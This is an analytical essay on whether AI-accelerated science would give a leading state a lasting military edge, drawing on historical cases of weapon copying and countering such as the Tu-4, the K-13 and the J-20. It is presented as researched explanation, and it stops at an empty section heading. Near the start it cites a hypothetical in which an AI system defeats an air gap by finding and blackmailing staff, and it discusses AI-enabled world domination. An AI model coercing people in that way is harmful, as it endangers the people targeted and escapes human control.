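# How rivals copy and counter breakthrough weapons, and whether AI-accelerated science favours the leader

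## The claim that faster science gives the leader a lasting military advantage

A breakthrough weapon is a weapon or military system that gives its first owner a large advantage because rivals have neither an equivalent nor a defence. The atomic bomb of 1945 is the usual example. Such advantages tend to fade because rivals build the same weapon or learn to counter it. Over roughly the last decade, some writers on artificial intelligence have argued that AI may soon end this pattern. If AI systems can do the work of scientists and engineers, the country with the best AI might pull so far ahead in weapons that no other country catches up. The argument has reached the US Senate, and it influences how American officials and AI companies talk about competition with China.

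Here, the leader is the state that first has a capability, and the follower is the rival that responds to it. One possible response is imitation, which means building a weapon that does what the leader's weapon does, whatever the source of the knowledge, including theft. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2018) gives the Soviet atomic bomb as an example of states using espionage to copy technologies that nobody sells.

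The other response is a countermeasure, which is a device, tactic or arrangement of forces that reduces a weapon's effect without copying the weapon. The political scientist James Fearon gives a hypothetical example in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. If an AI system could break into the computers that control a country's nuclear forces, the country could counter it by physically disconnecting those computers from every outside network (an "air gap"). The attacker might then use a counter-countermeasure, a change to the weapon that restores its effect, such as having the AI find and blackmail the people who work behind the gap.

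Fielding a weapon, which means getting a working design to trained units in useful numbers, can be harder than designing it. Horowitz writes that the Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare and failed because it is very difficult to run the ship, launch and recover its aircraft, and coordinate with the rest of the fleet all at the same time.

The window of advantage is the time between the leader's fielding of a weapon and the follower's fielding of a copy or a countermeasure, whichever comes first. The chronology in *Are you really in a race?*, an essay about the atomic scientists, gives a rough figure for the bomb. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, and the Soviet Union carried out its first successful test on 29 August 1949, a little over four years later. (The true window was somewhat longer, since one test device is not a fielded weapon.)

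### Research leads, fielded advantages and political results

People who argue about AI and military power often conflate a research lead, an advantage in fielded weapons, and the political results of that advantage. A country can have one without the others more easily than one might expect.

Britain's Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. It was also the world's best navy at using battleships, and so, according to Horowitz, it saw the carrier mostly as a way to launch spotter planes for them. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in the battleship, realised that a carrier was a mobile airfield that could strike on its own, and they gained the military advantage. Similarly, in the land war of 1940, Germany, France and Britain all had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, but Germany had a better idea of how to use them together.

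Even a state with a deployed military advantage may fail to coerce its rival. The United States has thousands more nuclear warheads than North Korea and far larger forces of nearly every other kind, yet Fearon finds no sign that this has let it coerce the Kim regime into stopping its weapons programme. He argues that nuclear weapons made great-power confrontations less like wrestling matches, which the stronger side wins, and more like auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weak state that cares enough about the stakes can outbid a strong one.

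### The argument in four premises

The claim that AI-accelerated science would give the leading state a lasting military lead needs all of the following:

1. AI speeds up the leader's military science.
2. Rivals cannot copy the results in time.
3. Rivals cannot counter them in time.
4. The leader can field the resulting weapons, and use the advantage, before either happens.

Someone can find each premise quite plausible and still doubt the conclusion. If each of the four had an 80% chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance that all of them hold would be about 41%. They are not really independent, since a follower with poor AI would presumably struggle both to copy and to counter, so the true figure would be higher than 41%. But whatever the probabilities, the follower needs to be fast at only one of copying and countering to prevent a lasting advantage.

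Under premise 4, even a short window is enough if the leader uses it to end the competition. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a school of thought in which the winner of an AI race forcibly stops every other AI programme, by threat or attack, and so makes a temporary lead permanent. But the follower can anticipate this, and *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that a state facing imminent domination would have strong incentives to sabotage the leader's project or strike its data centres. Sabotage or a strike would defeat premise 4 without being imitation or an ordinary countermeasure, since it would come before there was any weapon to copy or counter.

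Different evidence bears on each premise. Measurements of how much AI speeds up research and testing bear on premise 1. The history of espionage, captured equipment and failed attempts at copying bears on premise 2. So does the size of the gap between American and Chinese AI, because a follower with good AI of its own can rediscover what it cannot steal. The radio war that began in 1940 and the drone war in Ukraine test premise 3, because in both, each side kept countering the other's measures. The record of states that did stay ahead bears on premise 4, as do leaders' choices about when to reveal a weapon and when to hide it.

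The case for premise 1 rests partly on cost. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) lists, among the assumptions behind how states now compete in science, that trying ten thousand solutions to a hard problem is almost always too expensive. AI agents could make this affordable even if each attempt is much worse than a human team's. If an AI attempt is a hundred times less likely to succeed but a thousand times cheaper, each success costs a tenth as much. This calculation leaves out the cost of telling successes from failures, which is small for software or a mathematical proof but can be very large for a missile.

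Fearon focuses on what has to happen after the idea. If an AI system works out how to make drone swarms fight extremely well, someone still has to build factories and production lines, and then an armed force has to make thousands of further decisions to turn the product into something its units can use. People inside those organisations disagree about the decisions and have information that nobody else has. Premise 4 could therefore be false even if premise 1 is entirely true of the laboratory.

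### Who makes the claim, and how strongly

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, states this claim most fully in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He writes about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and pictures billions of automated scientists and engineers compressing a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years might then be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological edge over Iraq in 1991. If AI systems improve their successors fast enough (an "intelligence explosion"), he thinks a lead of months could be decisive. He expects the advantage to hold even against nuclear weapons, because better sensors would find submarines and swarms of tiny drones would disable the enemy's arsenal from within.

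Aschenbrenner's numbers match only roughly. He puts the gap between the coalition and Iraq at 20 to 30 years. If a century of progress takes a decade, a one-year lead is worth ten years of ordinary progress, so the leader would need a lead of two or three years, or even faster progress, to reproduce that gap.

Aschenbrenner makes this claim about superintelligence, not military technology in general. He writes that a country can fall behind in stealth or hypersonic missiles and make up for it elsewhere, but he thinks superintelligence would improve everything at once, leaving the follower nowhere to compensate. He treats the secrecy in premise 2 as a goal for the United States, not a safe prediction. Given the security he saw at American AI companies in 2024, he expected China to be able to steal the key algorithms or the trained models and start its own intelligence explosion. For premise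 3, he relies mostly on the size of the gap, arguing that a force that far behind will not have the means to counter what it faces.

Others hold versions of the same view. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, liken a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs, though they conclude that states should deter one another from seeking that position. Amadori and colleagues call this view the "dominance doctrine" and describe two feedbacks in it: AI that does AI research widens the leader's lead in AI, and that AI then produces weapons nobody else can match. They also quote Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, on the possibility of turning a temporary lead into a durable advantage. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds a "durable lead assumption" in the Trump administration's executive order on AI and in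 Google's advice to the government, and criticises both for treating a temporary advantage in speed as permanent.

The US Senate heard a much weaker version of the claim in March 2025 from Jim Mitre of RAND, a nonprofit research organisation that does much of its work on defence. His testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), listed five security problems that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI at or above human level across most cognitive tasks) could pose. The first was that AGI "might" give a significant first-mover advantage through the sudden appearance of a "decisive wonder weapon". His example was a cyber capability so good at finding holes in an enemy's defences that a single attack would leave the enemy unable to strike back in kind. In his recorded remarks, Mitre said the government should look for "potential pathways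 to a wonder weapon".

People who cite the wonder weapon from Mitre's testimony tend to overlook the second problem on his list. There he says that, historically, being able to adopt a new military technology has mattered more than being first to the breakthrough. This point, which he takes from Horowitz's earlier work, fits poorly with any reading of the testimony as a forecast of dominance.

Some candidate wonder weapons are also more believable than others. NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of a later talk by Mitre, adds another candidate, tools that accurately predict the outcomes of complex scenarios. Fearon gives a good reason to doubt such tools. Wars are one-off events that depend on vast amounts of information nobody has, and a general who privately tosses a coin to choose his line of attack makes that choice unpredictable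 to any machine, at least until he sends the order. This objection does not apply to the cyber weapon.

By April 2026, two other RAND authors, Frelinger and Mueller, had warned in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) that expecting an "overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage" drives states to race. The expectation can have this effect whether or not it is true. They recommend that the United States invest in resilience and in ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces.

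### Horowitz's objection: AI as an enabling technology

Horowitz made the best-known opposing case six years before Aschenbrenner's essay. He argued that AI is an enabling technology like electricity or the internal combustion engine, with uses across the whole economy, rather than a weapon like a missile or a submarine. Expensive, complex technologies with purely military uses, such as stealth, spread slowly, but technologies with commercial uses spread fast because companies everywhere have reason to develop, copy and sell them. Railways gave nineteenth-century armies a new way to move and mass troops, but no country could keep an advantage in them for long because trade spread them around the world.

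Horowitz set out two scenarios for military AI. If the AI that armies need stays close to commercial AI, it spreads quickly and the first mover gains little. If the important military uses have no civilian counterpart, such as software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed, or if computing costs shut out all but the richest states, first movers could gain a good deal. He leaned towards neither scenario, though he called stealth an outlier, uniquely hard to copy compared with other military technologies of the past few hundred years.

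One limit on how this applies to the four premises is that Horowitz was writing in 2018 about narrow AI, systems built for one task. He gives general AI only a few sentences, in which he says it is unlikely that one country would get far enough ahead to consolidate its lead before the others caught up. Aschenbrenner's argument is about that case.

The other limit is that the enabling technology can spread at a different speed from the weapons it helps to design.

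If AI spreads quickly, it weakens premise 1 first, because the leader is no longer the only one whose science speeds up. It weakens premises 2 and 3 only to the extent that followers can use their own AI to develop copies and countermeasures. Even if every major power had excellent AI, one of them might use it to design something as hard to copy as stealth.

### Decisive strategic advantage

The strongest versions of the claim use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote his definition, a lead in technology and other respects that is large enough for its holder "to achieve complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines the term as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power, and adds that the holder can sustain this position indefinitely.

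The standard for a decisive strategic advantage is very high and changes over time. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today, and that domination may require much more than the power to destroy. A weapon can decide a war, or a decade of diplomacy, without bringing its owner close to controlling the world. The American atomic monopoly fell short of that control, as did the drones that, on Fearon's account, helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh.

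Fearon thinks only a first strike that reliably destroys the rival's arsenal, or a near-perfect defence against whatever survives, would be enough against a nuclear-armed rival. He considers both unlikely, since nobody can rehearse either at full scale and the rival has many cheap ways to make them harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if AI improves in many small steps, being one step ahead may not let the leader dominate a rival. They imagine a leader at capability level 30 who could dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29.

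Part of this dispute is about what powers writers may assume AI will have. Fearon complains that if they can credit it with any power the laws of physics allow, the discussion turns into Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They seem right, but their reply leaves the possibility open without showing that it is likely. Anyone who says that rivals will fail to copy or counter a weapon nobody can yet describe still needs a reason to think so, and the obvious place to look for one is how rivals responded to earlier weapons.

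## What a rival learns from a weapon it has seen, captured or stolen

How fast a follower responds to a new weapon depends partly on how it learned about the weapon. There are roughly five sources of knowledge, and a follower usually has more than one.

| Source | What the follower learns | What it still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing that the weapon works | The problem has a solution | How the weapon works and how to build it |
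| Watching the weapon in use | Its size, speed, range and tactics, and the frequency and timing of any radio signals it sends | What is inside, and any abilities the owner has not yet used |
| Capturing or buying a specimen | The shape, weight and material of every part, and how the parts fit together | How to make the parts, how precise they must be, and which alternatives failed in testing |
| Stealing the designs | Exact dimensions and permitted errors, materials, software, sometimes test results | Whatever the designers never wrote down, and how to set up production |
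| Discovering the same thing independently | A full understanding of its own version | The details of the leader's version, including its weak points |

### Knowing that it can be done

A rival that knows only that a weapon works still avoids a risk the leader had to take, which is spending years on something that turns out to be impossible. People often call this the demonstration effect. Even a few facts about a working weapon also narrow the rival's search by ruling out many ways of building it.

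Suppose engineers have ten possible approaches to a weapon, each takes a year to try, and they believe there is a 30% chance that exactly one works. If they try them in turn until one works or none are left, they can expect the project to take about 8.7 years. Since 70% of such projects fail, that comes to about 29 years of work per success. A follower who knows that one of the ten works can expect to take 5.5 years. If it also knows that the weapon fits under the wing of a small fighter, and this rules out six of the approaches, it can expect to take 2.5 years.

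Those numbers are invented, and real engineers would often give up early, but a demonstration also makes that less likely. After five failures, engineers with no outside news should put the chance that any of the remaining five options will work at about 18%, and they may well lose their funding. If a follower's original list was complete and it has seen the weapon work, it knows that one of the remaining five will succeed.

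Before the Sidewinder, an American missile that steers towards the heat of an aircraft's engine, people had reason to doubt that a small heat-seeking missile could work. *Freedom's Flying Snake* recounts that tests in the 1940s had found that infrared devices struggled to track aircraft, and that the first designs for an infrared weapon were as heavy as radar-guided ones. The US Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics wanted any large missile to hit bombers from as far away as possible, which favoured radar. After Sidewinders shot down Chinese fighters in September 1958, rivals knew that a small heat-seeking missile could work.

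The demonstration effect is small if nobody doubted that a weapon was possible. Soviet designers knew without seeing the American B-29 that a large long-range bomber could fly, and they were already working on one of their own.

### Watching a weapon in use

Some weapons reveal a lot just by operating. A radar has to transmit, so anyone with a receiver in range can record its frequency and the length and spacing of its pulses. These measurements give an enemy much of what it needs to jam the radar, but only a small part of what it needs to build one.

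Without signals to record, observers must infer more and can be badly wrong. Ingenium's *An American in Moscow* describes how the West learned that the Soviet Union was copying the B-29. A German newspaper reported it in November 1946, but most aviation experts dismissed the story because they thought Soviet industry was too backward. Then they heard that the Soviet government had tried to buy B-29 wheels, tyres and brakes that year.

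On 3 August 1947, three of the new Tu-4 bombers flew over an air show near Moscow. Western observers could still think these were the three intact B-29s that had landed in the Soviet Union during the war and that the Soviets had kept. But a fourth aircraft followed, a passenger version that was clearly not one of the captured bombers, so observers could infer that at least one of the four was new. Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R* explains that the passenger aircraft was not entirely new, because it contained parts from a dismantled B-29. Few of the observers realised that the Soviets had barely managed to get all four into the air.

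### The Tu-4

The Tu-4 project began after a B-29 with electrical trouble landed at Vladivostok on 29 July 1944, following a raid on Manchuria. Two more landed in November, and a fourth crashed nearby. The Soviet Union did not want to provoke Japan, with which it was not yet at war, so it held the crews for months and never returned the aircraft.

Soviet intelligence already had manuals, photographs and stolen technical material on the B-29. But Stalin didn't order a copy until 22 June 1945, after Soviet pilots had flown one of the captured aircraft and the navy had sent Moscow an enthusiastic report. He put the designer Andrei Tupolev in charge of the copy and cancelled Tupolev's own new bomber, which Tupolev thought could surpass the B-29 in range and payload.

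Tupolev's engineers took one B-29 apart, kept a second on the ground as a reference, and continued to fly the third. They measured and photographed about 105,000 parts, worked out what each was made of, and assigned each to a design team. A thousand draftsmen produced 40,000 detailed drawings, and more than 900 factories and institutes took part in the work.

Stalin insisted on an exact copy of the B-29 because any change to one part would force changes to others. This is a sensible rule for people who do not fully understand a design, but Tupolev's engineers could not follow it. The B-29's aluminium skin was a sixteenth of an inch (1.5875 millimetres) thick, and Soviet plants could not make sheet of that thickness, so Tupolev used sheets between 0.8 and 1.8 millimetres. The engineers therefore had to redo a good deal of the structural engineering, even though they had all of the B-29's dimensions.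 According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009), they analysed the strength each aluminium part needed to decide whether a slightly thicker or thinner piece would do. The finished aircraft was within about one percent of its intended weight.

They also replaced the American machine guns with Soviet cannon and used a Soviet engine. The engine was descended from designs the country had built for years under licence from Wright, which made the B-29's engines. Without that experience, the engine might have been the hardest part. They did copy the system that let gunners aim distant turrets by computer, which Western observers had thought was beyond Soviet industry. But Soviet factories could not make the huge tyres, so agents went to buy them on the war-surplus market in the West.

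Captured weapons can also have faults that the copier does not know about. Ingenium notes that the Soviet engineers probably did not know that the B-29s they were copying still had many teething problems. The Tu-4 had many of its own, including overheating engines, runaway propellers and landing gear that would not extend.

The first Tu-4, the Soviet copy of the B-29, left the factory on 28 February 1947, and the type became properly operational in 1948 and 1949. By 1950 the Soviet Union had nine regiments of 32 aircraft each. The B-29 had entered combat in June 1944, so the window of advantage was four to five years if copying is the only response counted. A purely Soviet bomber was not due in service until the early 1950s, so copying saved perhaps two to four years.

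By then the B-29 was getting old. B-29s suffered heavily in the Korean War, which reinforced the Soviet view that the Tu-4 was obsolete, and by 1954 the Soviet Union was dismantling its Tu-4s. The Tu-4 could also reach Chicago or New York only on a one-way mission. Soviet industry probably gained the lasting benefit, because it had to master new materials, electronics and production methods to build the bomber.

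### The Sidewinder

The Sidewinder was a far simpler machine, and the Soviet Union copied it faster. In 1958 Taiwan's pilots often could not get their American F-86 fighters within gun range of Chinese MiG-17s, which could fly higher and faster. According to The War Zone's *The Legendary Sidewinder Missile Made Its First Kill Over The Taiwan Strait*, the United States rushed them the Sidewinder, which they first used successfully on 24 September. At least one Sidewinder hit a MiG-17 without exploding, and the pilot flew home with it stuck in his aircraft.

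Historians give conflicting accounts of how the Soviet Union got hold of the Sidewinder. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) lists China's failure to hand over a captured Sidewinder among the reasons Soviet help with China's nuclear programme broke down. In other accounts, the Chinese eventually gave way, and damaged components reached a factory in Moscow around the end of 1958. Both could be true if China refused at first.

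Workers at the factory had to sort roughly 2,000 Sidewinder pieces before anyone could copy them. The engineer in charge, I. I. Toropov, had also copied the B-29's gun-control system. Soviet engineer Gennadiy Sokolovskiy, quoted in EurAsian Times, called the Sidewinder "a university offering a course in missile construction technology". The Soviet copy, the K-13, entered limited service in 1960, and a mass-production version followed in 1962.

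The engineers could learn from the specimen how functions were divided among the parts. The Americans had put the heat-seeker in the missile instead of connecting it to a bulky fire-control system on the fighter. A rival who had only watched the missile fly would have had to guess this.

China had the captured missile before the Soviet Union did, but it was much poorer and had far less experience with missiles. The Soviet Union took about two years to copy the missile, while China took nine, even with Soviet help. China finished testing its version, the PL-2, in 1967, five years after the Soviets had agreed to supply K-13 technology.

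A captured or stolen weapon also shows a rival only the design as it was when that weapon was built. The Americans kept improving the Sidewinder, so the Soviets needed a newer one. Thieves later posted one to Moscow, and an improved Soviet version followed in 1974. The early Soviet copies had serious shortcomings, as The War Zone points out, but so did the early Sidewinders.

### The Shahed-136 and its copies

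The Iranian Shahed-136 is a propeller-driven drone that can fly more than a thousand kilometres to a set of coordinates and explode there. Its engine is a copy of a German one. Common estimates put the cost of building it at $20,000 to $50,000, much less than that of most of the missiles fired at it. Russia began using it against Ukraine in September 2022, under the name Geran-2.

Iran sold Russia the technology along with the drones, so Russia did not have to work out the design from a specimen. Leaked factory documents that the Washington Post described in August 2023 set out a plan to build 6,000 drones at Alabuga, in Tatarstan. Workers would first assemble Iranian kits, then make the airframes themselves, and finally build nearly the whole drone in Russia. By July 2023, less than a year after the first attacks, investigators from Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons, had examined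 Russian-made drones in Ukraine.

The Russian version has a different airframe material and Russian navigation electronics, and later models have a heavier warhead and antennas that resist jamming. A Ukrainian intelligence source told CNN in August 2025 that the cost to Russia had fallen from about $200,000 per drone in 2022 to about $70,000. The 2022 figure is far above the usual estimates of what the drone costs to build, so Iran was presumably charging a good deal for the design and the help.

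LUCAS, the Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System, is an American drone reportedly modelled on the Shahed. Its maker, SpektreWorks of Arizona, had built a similar drone as a target for air-defence crews training against Shahed-type drones. The Pentagon displayed LUCAS, which reportedly costs about $35,000, in July 2025. That December, US Central Command announced that it had a squadron of the drones in the Middle East. LUCAS is smaller than the Shahed and carries a lighter warhead, and some versions have a satellite link.

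That puts the American squadron more than three years behind Russia's first use of the drone, longer than the Soviet Union took to copy the Sidewinder. The armed forces probably did not want such a drone for much of that time, because they had built their plans around smaller numbers of much better missiles. A slow propeller drone is unlikely to have been so difficult for American engineers.

### Stolen and purchased designs

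Drawings can contain facts that no one can measure on a specimen. An engineer with one captured part can measure its diameter, but not how far the diameter can vary before the part stops working. The designer's drawing gives the permitted range. But a follower that has only the drawings has no working example to compare its copy with.

Theft helped the Soviet atomic bomb project, and Chinese hackers have taken data on American stealth fighters. A rival that gets a weapon's specifications can build the weapon or look for weaknesses to exploit, according to *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (Ward and MacGregor, 2022), a study for MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. Exploiting a weakness may require much less industry, so a rival that can't copy a weapon can still benefit from stealing its design.

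Followers can also buy what they want to copy. China bought small numbers of Russian Su-27 fighters and S-300 air-defence systems and then made its own versions, the J-11 and the HQ-9. In 2019 the Russian state arms company Rostec complained of 500 cases of intellectual-property theft over 17 years.

In *Leapfrogs and Shortcuts*, Reynolds (2024) examines three cases between the 1980s and the early 2010s in which China illegally obtained American military technology. She concludes that China saved time and money by accepting more risk, but did not match the performance of the American original in any of the three. Three cases cannot establish a general rule. Even a worse copy can end the leader's advantage if it is good enough, just as the K-13 could endanger American pilots without being better than the Sidewinder.

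### What imitation costs

Reliable accounts of what these copies cost are hard to find, so the best figures come from commercial products. In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, Mansfield summarises a 1981 study he published with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner. They surveyed chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the north-eastern United States on 48 new products. Competitors had already imitated 34 of these, and for the other 14 the innovating firm estimated what imitation would take.

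On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as the original and took about 70% as long. The costs included research, factories, and the start of production and marketing, so the comparison is more useful for weapons than one of research budgets alone.

Costs varied widely around these averages. For about half the products, imitation cost either less than 40% or more than 90% as much as the original. For about one in seven, it cost at least as much as the original, often because the innovator had experience with related products that its rivals lacked. Similarly, Scherer (2015) notes that a company imitating a new airliner may have to spend as much money and time as the first company did. He also cites a 1987 survey by Levin and colleagues, which found that in 86% of industries, duplicating a major unpatented product cost more than half as much as the innovator's research and development.

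Patents did not prevent much copying. Competitors imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years. The firms behind two of the unpatented products thought a patent would have made imitation quicker and cheaper, because they would have had to publish information they were keeping secret.

As with these products, an imitator of a weapon has to find out how it works, build a prototype and set up production. But a company can usually buy its competitor's product, and many of the same components from the same suppliers. The Soviet Union had to wait for B-29s to land on its territory and then search for tyres. Mansfield's firms were also imitating legally, so the study doesn't show how much espionage would have saved them.

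Companies and states differ even more in their motives. A company will not imitate a product unless it expects a profit, so a high cost can protect the innovator. A state that feels threatened may pay almost anything, as Stalin did for the Tu-4. For weapons, the ratio of imitation time to innovation time is therefore probably more informative than the ratio of costs. The B-29 took roughly four and a half years from the US Army's requirement in early 1940 to its first combat. The Tu-4 took three to four years from Stalin's order to operational service, even though the Soviets had intact B-29s to copy and their engineers worked under threat of prison. The ratio is about 0.7 to 0.9, which is at or somewhat above Mansfield's average.

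If a follower starts work only when it sees the finished weapon, even a ratio of 0.7 gives the leader a seven-year window for a weapon that took ten years to develop. In practice, followers often start earlier because they have spies or were already working on the same problem.

### Finding the same thing independently

Keeping a discovery secret does not stop other people from making it. Public-key cryptography lets two people communicate secretly without first sharing a secret key. Anyone can encrypt a message with the receiver's published key, but only the receiver has the private key that decrypts it. James Ellis, of the British signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in 1970 that such a system was possible in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical version in 1973, and another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a different one in 1974.

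GCHQ kept all of this secret until 1997. In 1976 the American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published essentially Williamson's method, and in 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised essentially Cocks's. GCHQ's lead in practical methods therefore lasted only about two to four years.

The demonstration effect also helped researchers inside GCHQ. Ellis later wrote that everyone, including him, had thought secure communication without a shared secret was impossible. He changed his mind after reading a wartime Bell Telephone report on protecting phone calls, in which the receiver added noise to the line and then subtracted it. He couldn't use the method for his purpose, but it showed that the receiver could take part in the encryption. Cocks then heard that Ellis had proved a solution could exist, and found one in an evening.

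Cryptographic methods are easier to rediscover than most weapons, because a few people can find one with pencil and paper. A follower that came up with the idea for a bomber like the B-29 on its own would still have to build the engines.

An independent discovery can be hard to tell from one that began with a hint. Suppose one laboratory is close to solving a famous mathematical problem, but a second, which can run thousands of AI agents at once, publishes a solution first. The first laboratory suspects that the second had heard which method it was using, and the second denies it.

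If the suspicion is correct, the second laboratory needed only news of a promising method to know where to point its agents. If the denial is true, both laboratories were independently approaching the same result at about the same time. Outsiders cannot easily tell which happened, because a hint that saves months of searching may leave no trace in the finished proof.

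## Why a rival that knows the design may still be unable to build it

Chinese hackers broke into Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and took about fifty terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters. China also obtained the wreckage of an older American stealth aircraft, the F-117, and recruited engineers who had worked for Western aerospace companies. Few rivals have known so much about a leader's weapon. Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that all this helped China surprisingly little, because modern weapons are so complex that having the design is only a small part of being able to build one.

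### How complexity protects the leader

The Gillis argue against the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron's "advantage of backwardness", the idea that a country that starts late can skip the expensive research and adopt what already works. They accept that followers had this advantage in the early twentieth century, but think it has since shrunk a great deal.

The argument starts with the number of components in a combat aircraft, which rose from hundreds in the 1930s to tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on about 1,000 lines of software, while the F-22 has 1.7 million and the F-35 has 5.6 million.

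The number of ways parts can interfere with each other grows faster than the number of parts. Three hundred parts make about 45,000 pairs, but 300,000 parts make about 45 billion. In most pairs, the parts never affect each other, but engineers have to find the pairs in which they do. In an interview with Franz-Stefan Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority*, Mauro Gilli gave the example of a perfect component that can corrode faster than it should because of the electrochemical potential between it and the part next to it.

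Very small faults can also ruin a weapon. Three screw heads that stick out from a stealth aircraft's skin, even by less than an eighth of an inch, make the aircraft easier for radar to detect. In a jet engine, a difference of a tenth of a millimetre can determine whether a rotating part works with the parts around it. Builders of stealth aircraft have much less room to improvise than the Soviet engineers who made do with the wrong aluminium sheet for the Tu-4.

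Engineers learn to avoid such faults mostly through years of testing and tinkering. Much of what they learn is tacit knowledge, know-how that people and teams have but blueprints do not record. Someone with thirty years in manufacturing can often tell that one version of a part will be easier to make than another, without being able to say exactly why. The Gillis quote Ashton Carter, a former US defence secretary, and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". Tacit knowledge is also spread across many people. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so a defector could take only a small fraction of the know-how.

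Even the country that built a weapon can lose the knowledge needed to make it again. In the 1990s and again in 2005, the United States failed to reproduce Fogbank, a material it had made for nuclear warheads in the 1980s. It had kept few records of the process, and almost all the experts had retired or left. Making the material again took ten years and cost more than $90 million.

A follower also needs the laboratories, test sites, machine tools and trained people to use what it learns, which scholars of innovation call absorptive capacity. In the First World War, the car maker Rolls-Royce was delivering a reliable aircraft engine within a year of entering the business. The Gillis think civilian firms can now rarely make such a switch because military production demands a precision that civilian industry doesn't need. During the Cold War, the Walker spy ring gave the Soviet Union information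 on how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. The Soviet Union later bought better machines from a subsidiary of Toshiba, in breach of Western export controls. Lacking a tool may therefore delay a follower less than lacking thirty years of experience, which nobody can sell it.

### Germany's answer to the Dreadnought

The Gillis test their argument on two cases about a century apart. The first is HMS Dreadnought, a battleship Britain commissioned in 1906. It had the firepower of two or three earlier battleships, and its steam turbines made it faster than ships with the older piston engines. Dreadnought made every existing battleship obsolete, including Britain's own.

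Germany was badly placed to respond. It had bought most of its warships from Britain until 1876 and had only a little over ten years' experience of building modern ones. German naval yards had known of the all-big-gun idea since 1903 but went on developing obsolete designs until late 1905. Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the navy, obstructed German research on turbines because he feared he would lose political support for his fleet if ships became more expensive.

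Germany still matched the Dreadnought in three to five years. By 1910 or 1911, German companies were making modern turbines without foreign partners. Six inches of armour from Krupp, the German steelmaker, protected a ship about as well as eight inches of a British competitor's. According to the Gillis, 2.45% of British shells and 2.3% of German shells hit their targets at the Battle of Jutland in 1916.

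Complexity may be only part of the reason Germany was able to match the Dreadnought. Horowitz's book *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) suggests that the ship also devalued the old fleets, and newer naval powers such as Germany had less of an old fleet to lose. Britain still kept an advantage after Germany matched the ship, with 28 battleships of the new type at Jutland to Germany's 16.

### China's answer to the F-22

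The F-22 entered service in 2005, about twenty years after the programme began. China took roughly as long to develop its own stealth fighter, despite the stolen data. It began work in the late 1990s, showed the J-20 at the end of 2010 and put it into service in 2016 or 2017. By comparison, the Soviet Tu-4 took 70 to 90% as long as the B-29 it copied.

The Gillis also judged the J-20 much worse than the F-22. Its small forward wings and parts of its sides and rear made it easier to detect, and Chinese media reported problems with its flight-control software. The engine was the worst problem. China spent about $22 billion on engines for combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015, yet the engine intended for the J-20 exploded in a ground test in 2015, and by 2018 engineers reportedly still did not know why. At the Zhuhai air show that November, three of the four J-20s that performed had Russian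 engines.

China had struggled with less advanced fighters too. At one point the Chinese engines in the J-11 reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 hours, while the engines in the Russian original needed one every 400 hours.

The Gillis cite estimates of $100 million to $120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22. They put the saving at 14 to 20%, but their figures give 16 to 30%. Neither range is a good measure of what copying saved, because the price of one aircraft depends on wages and on how many the factory makes, while stolen designs mostly reduce development costs.

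Better evidence comes from a 2017 US Air Force study, which estimated that restarting F-22 production would cost $10 billion, even though the United States had all the designs and had been building the aircraft until 2011. Some of that money would presumably have gone on factories and tools rather than on recovering lost know-how.

The comparison is weakest in accounting for where each country started. The Gillis say they chose a case that should have been easy for China, whose economy grew by 3,092% between 1991 and 2017, compared with 88% for Germany's between 1890 and 1916. But growth rates don't measure how advanced each country was at the start. Germany already had Krupp and one of the world's best chemical industries, whereas China's aircraft industry in the 1990s had experience only with Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. Part of the difference between Germany's three to five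 years and China's twenty could be that China had further to go.

### Paying for a weapon and reorganising around it

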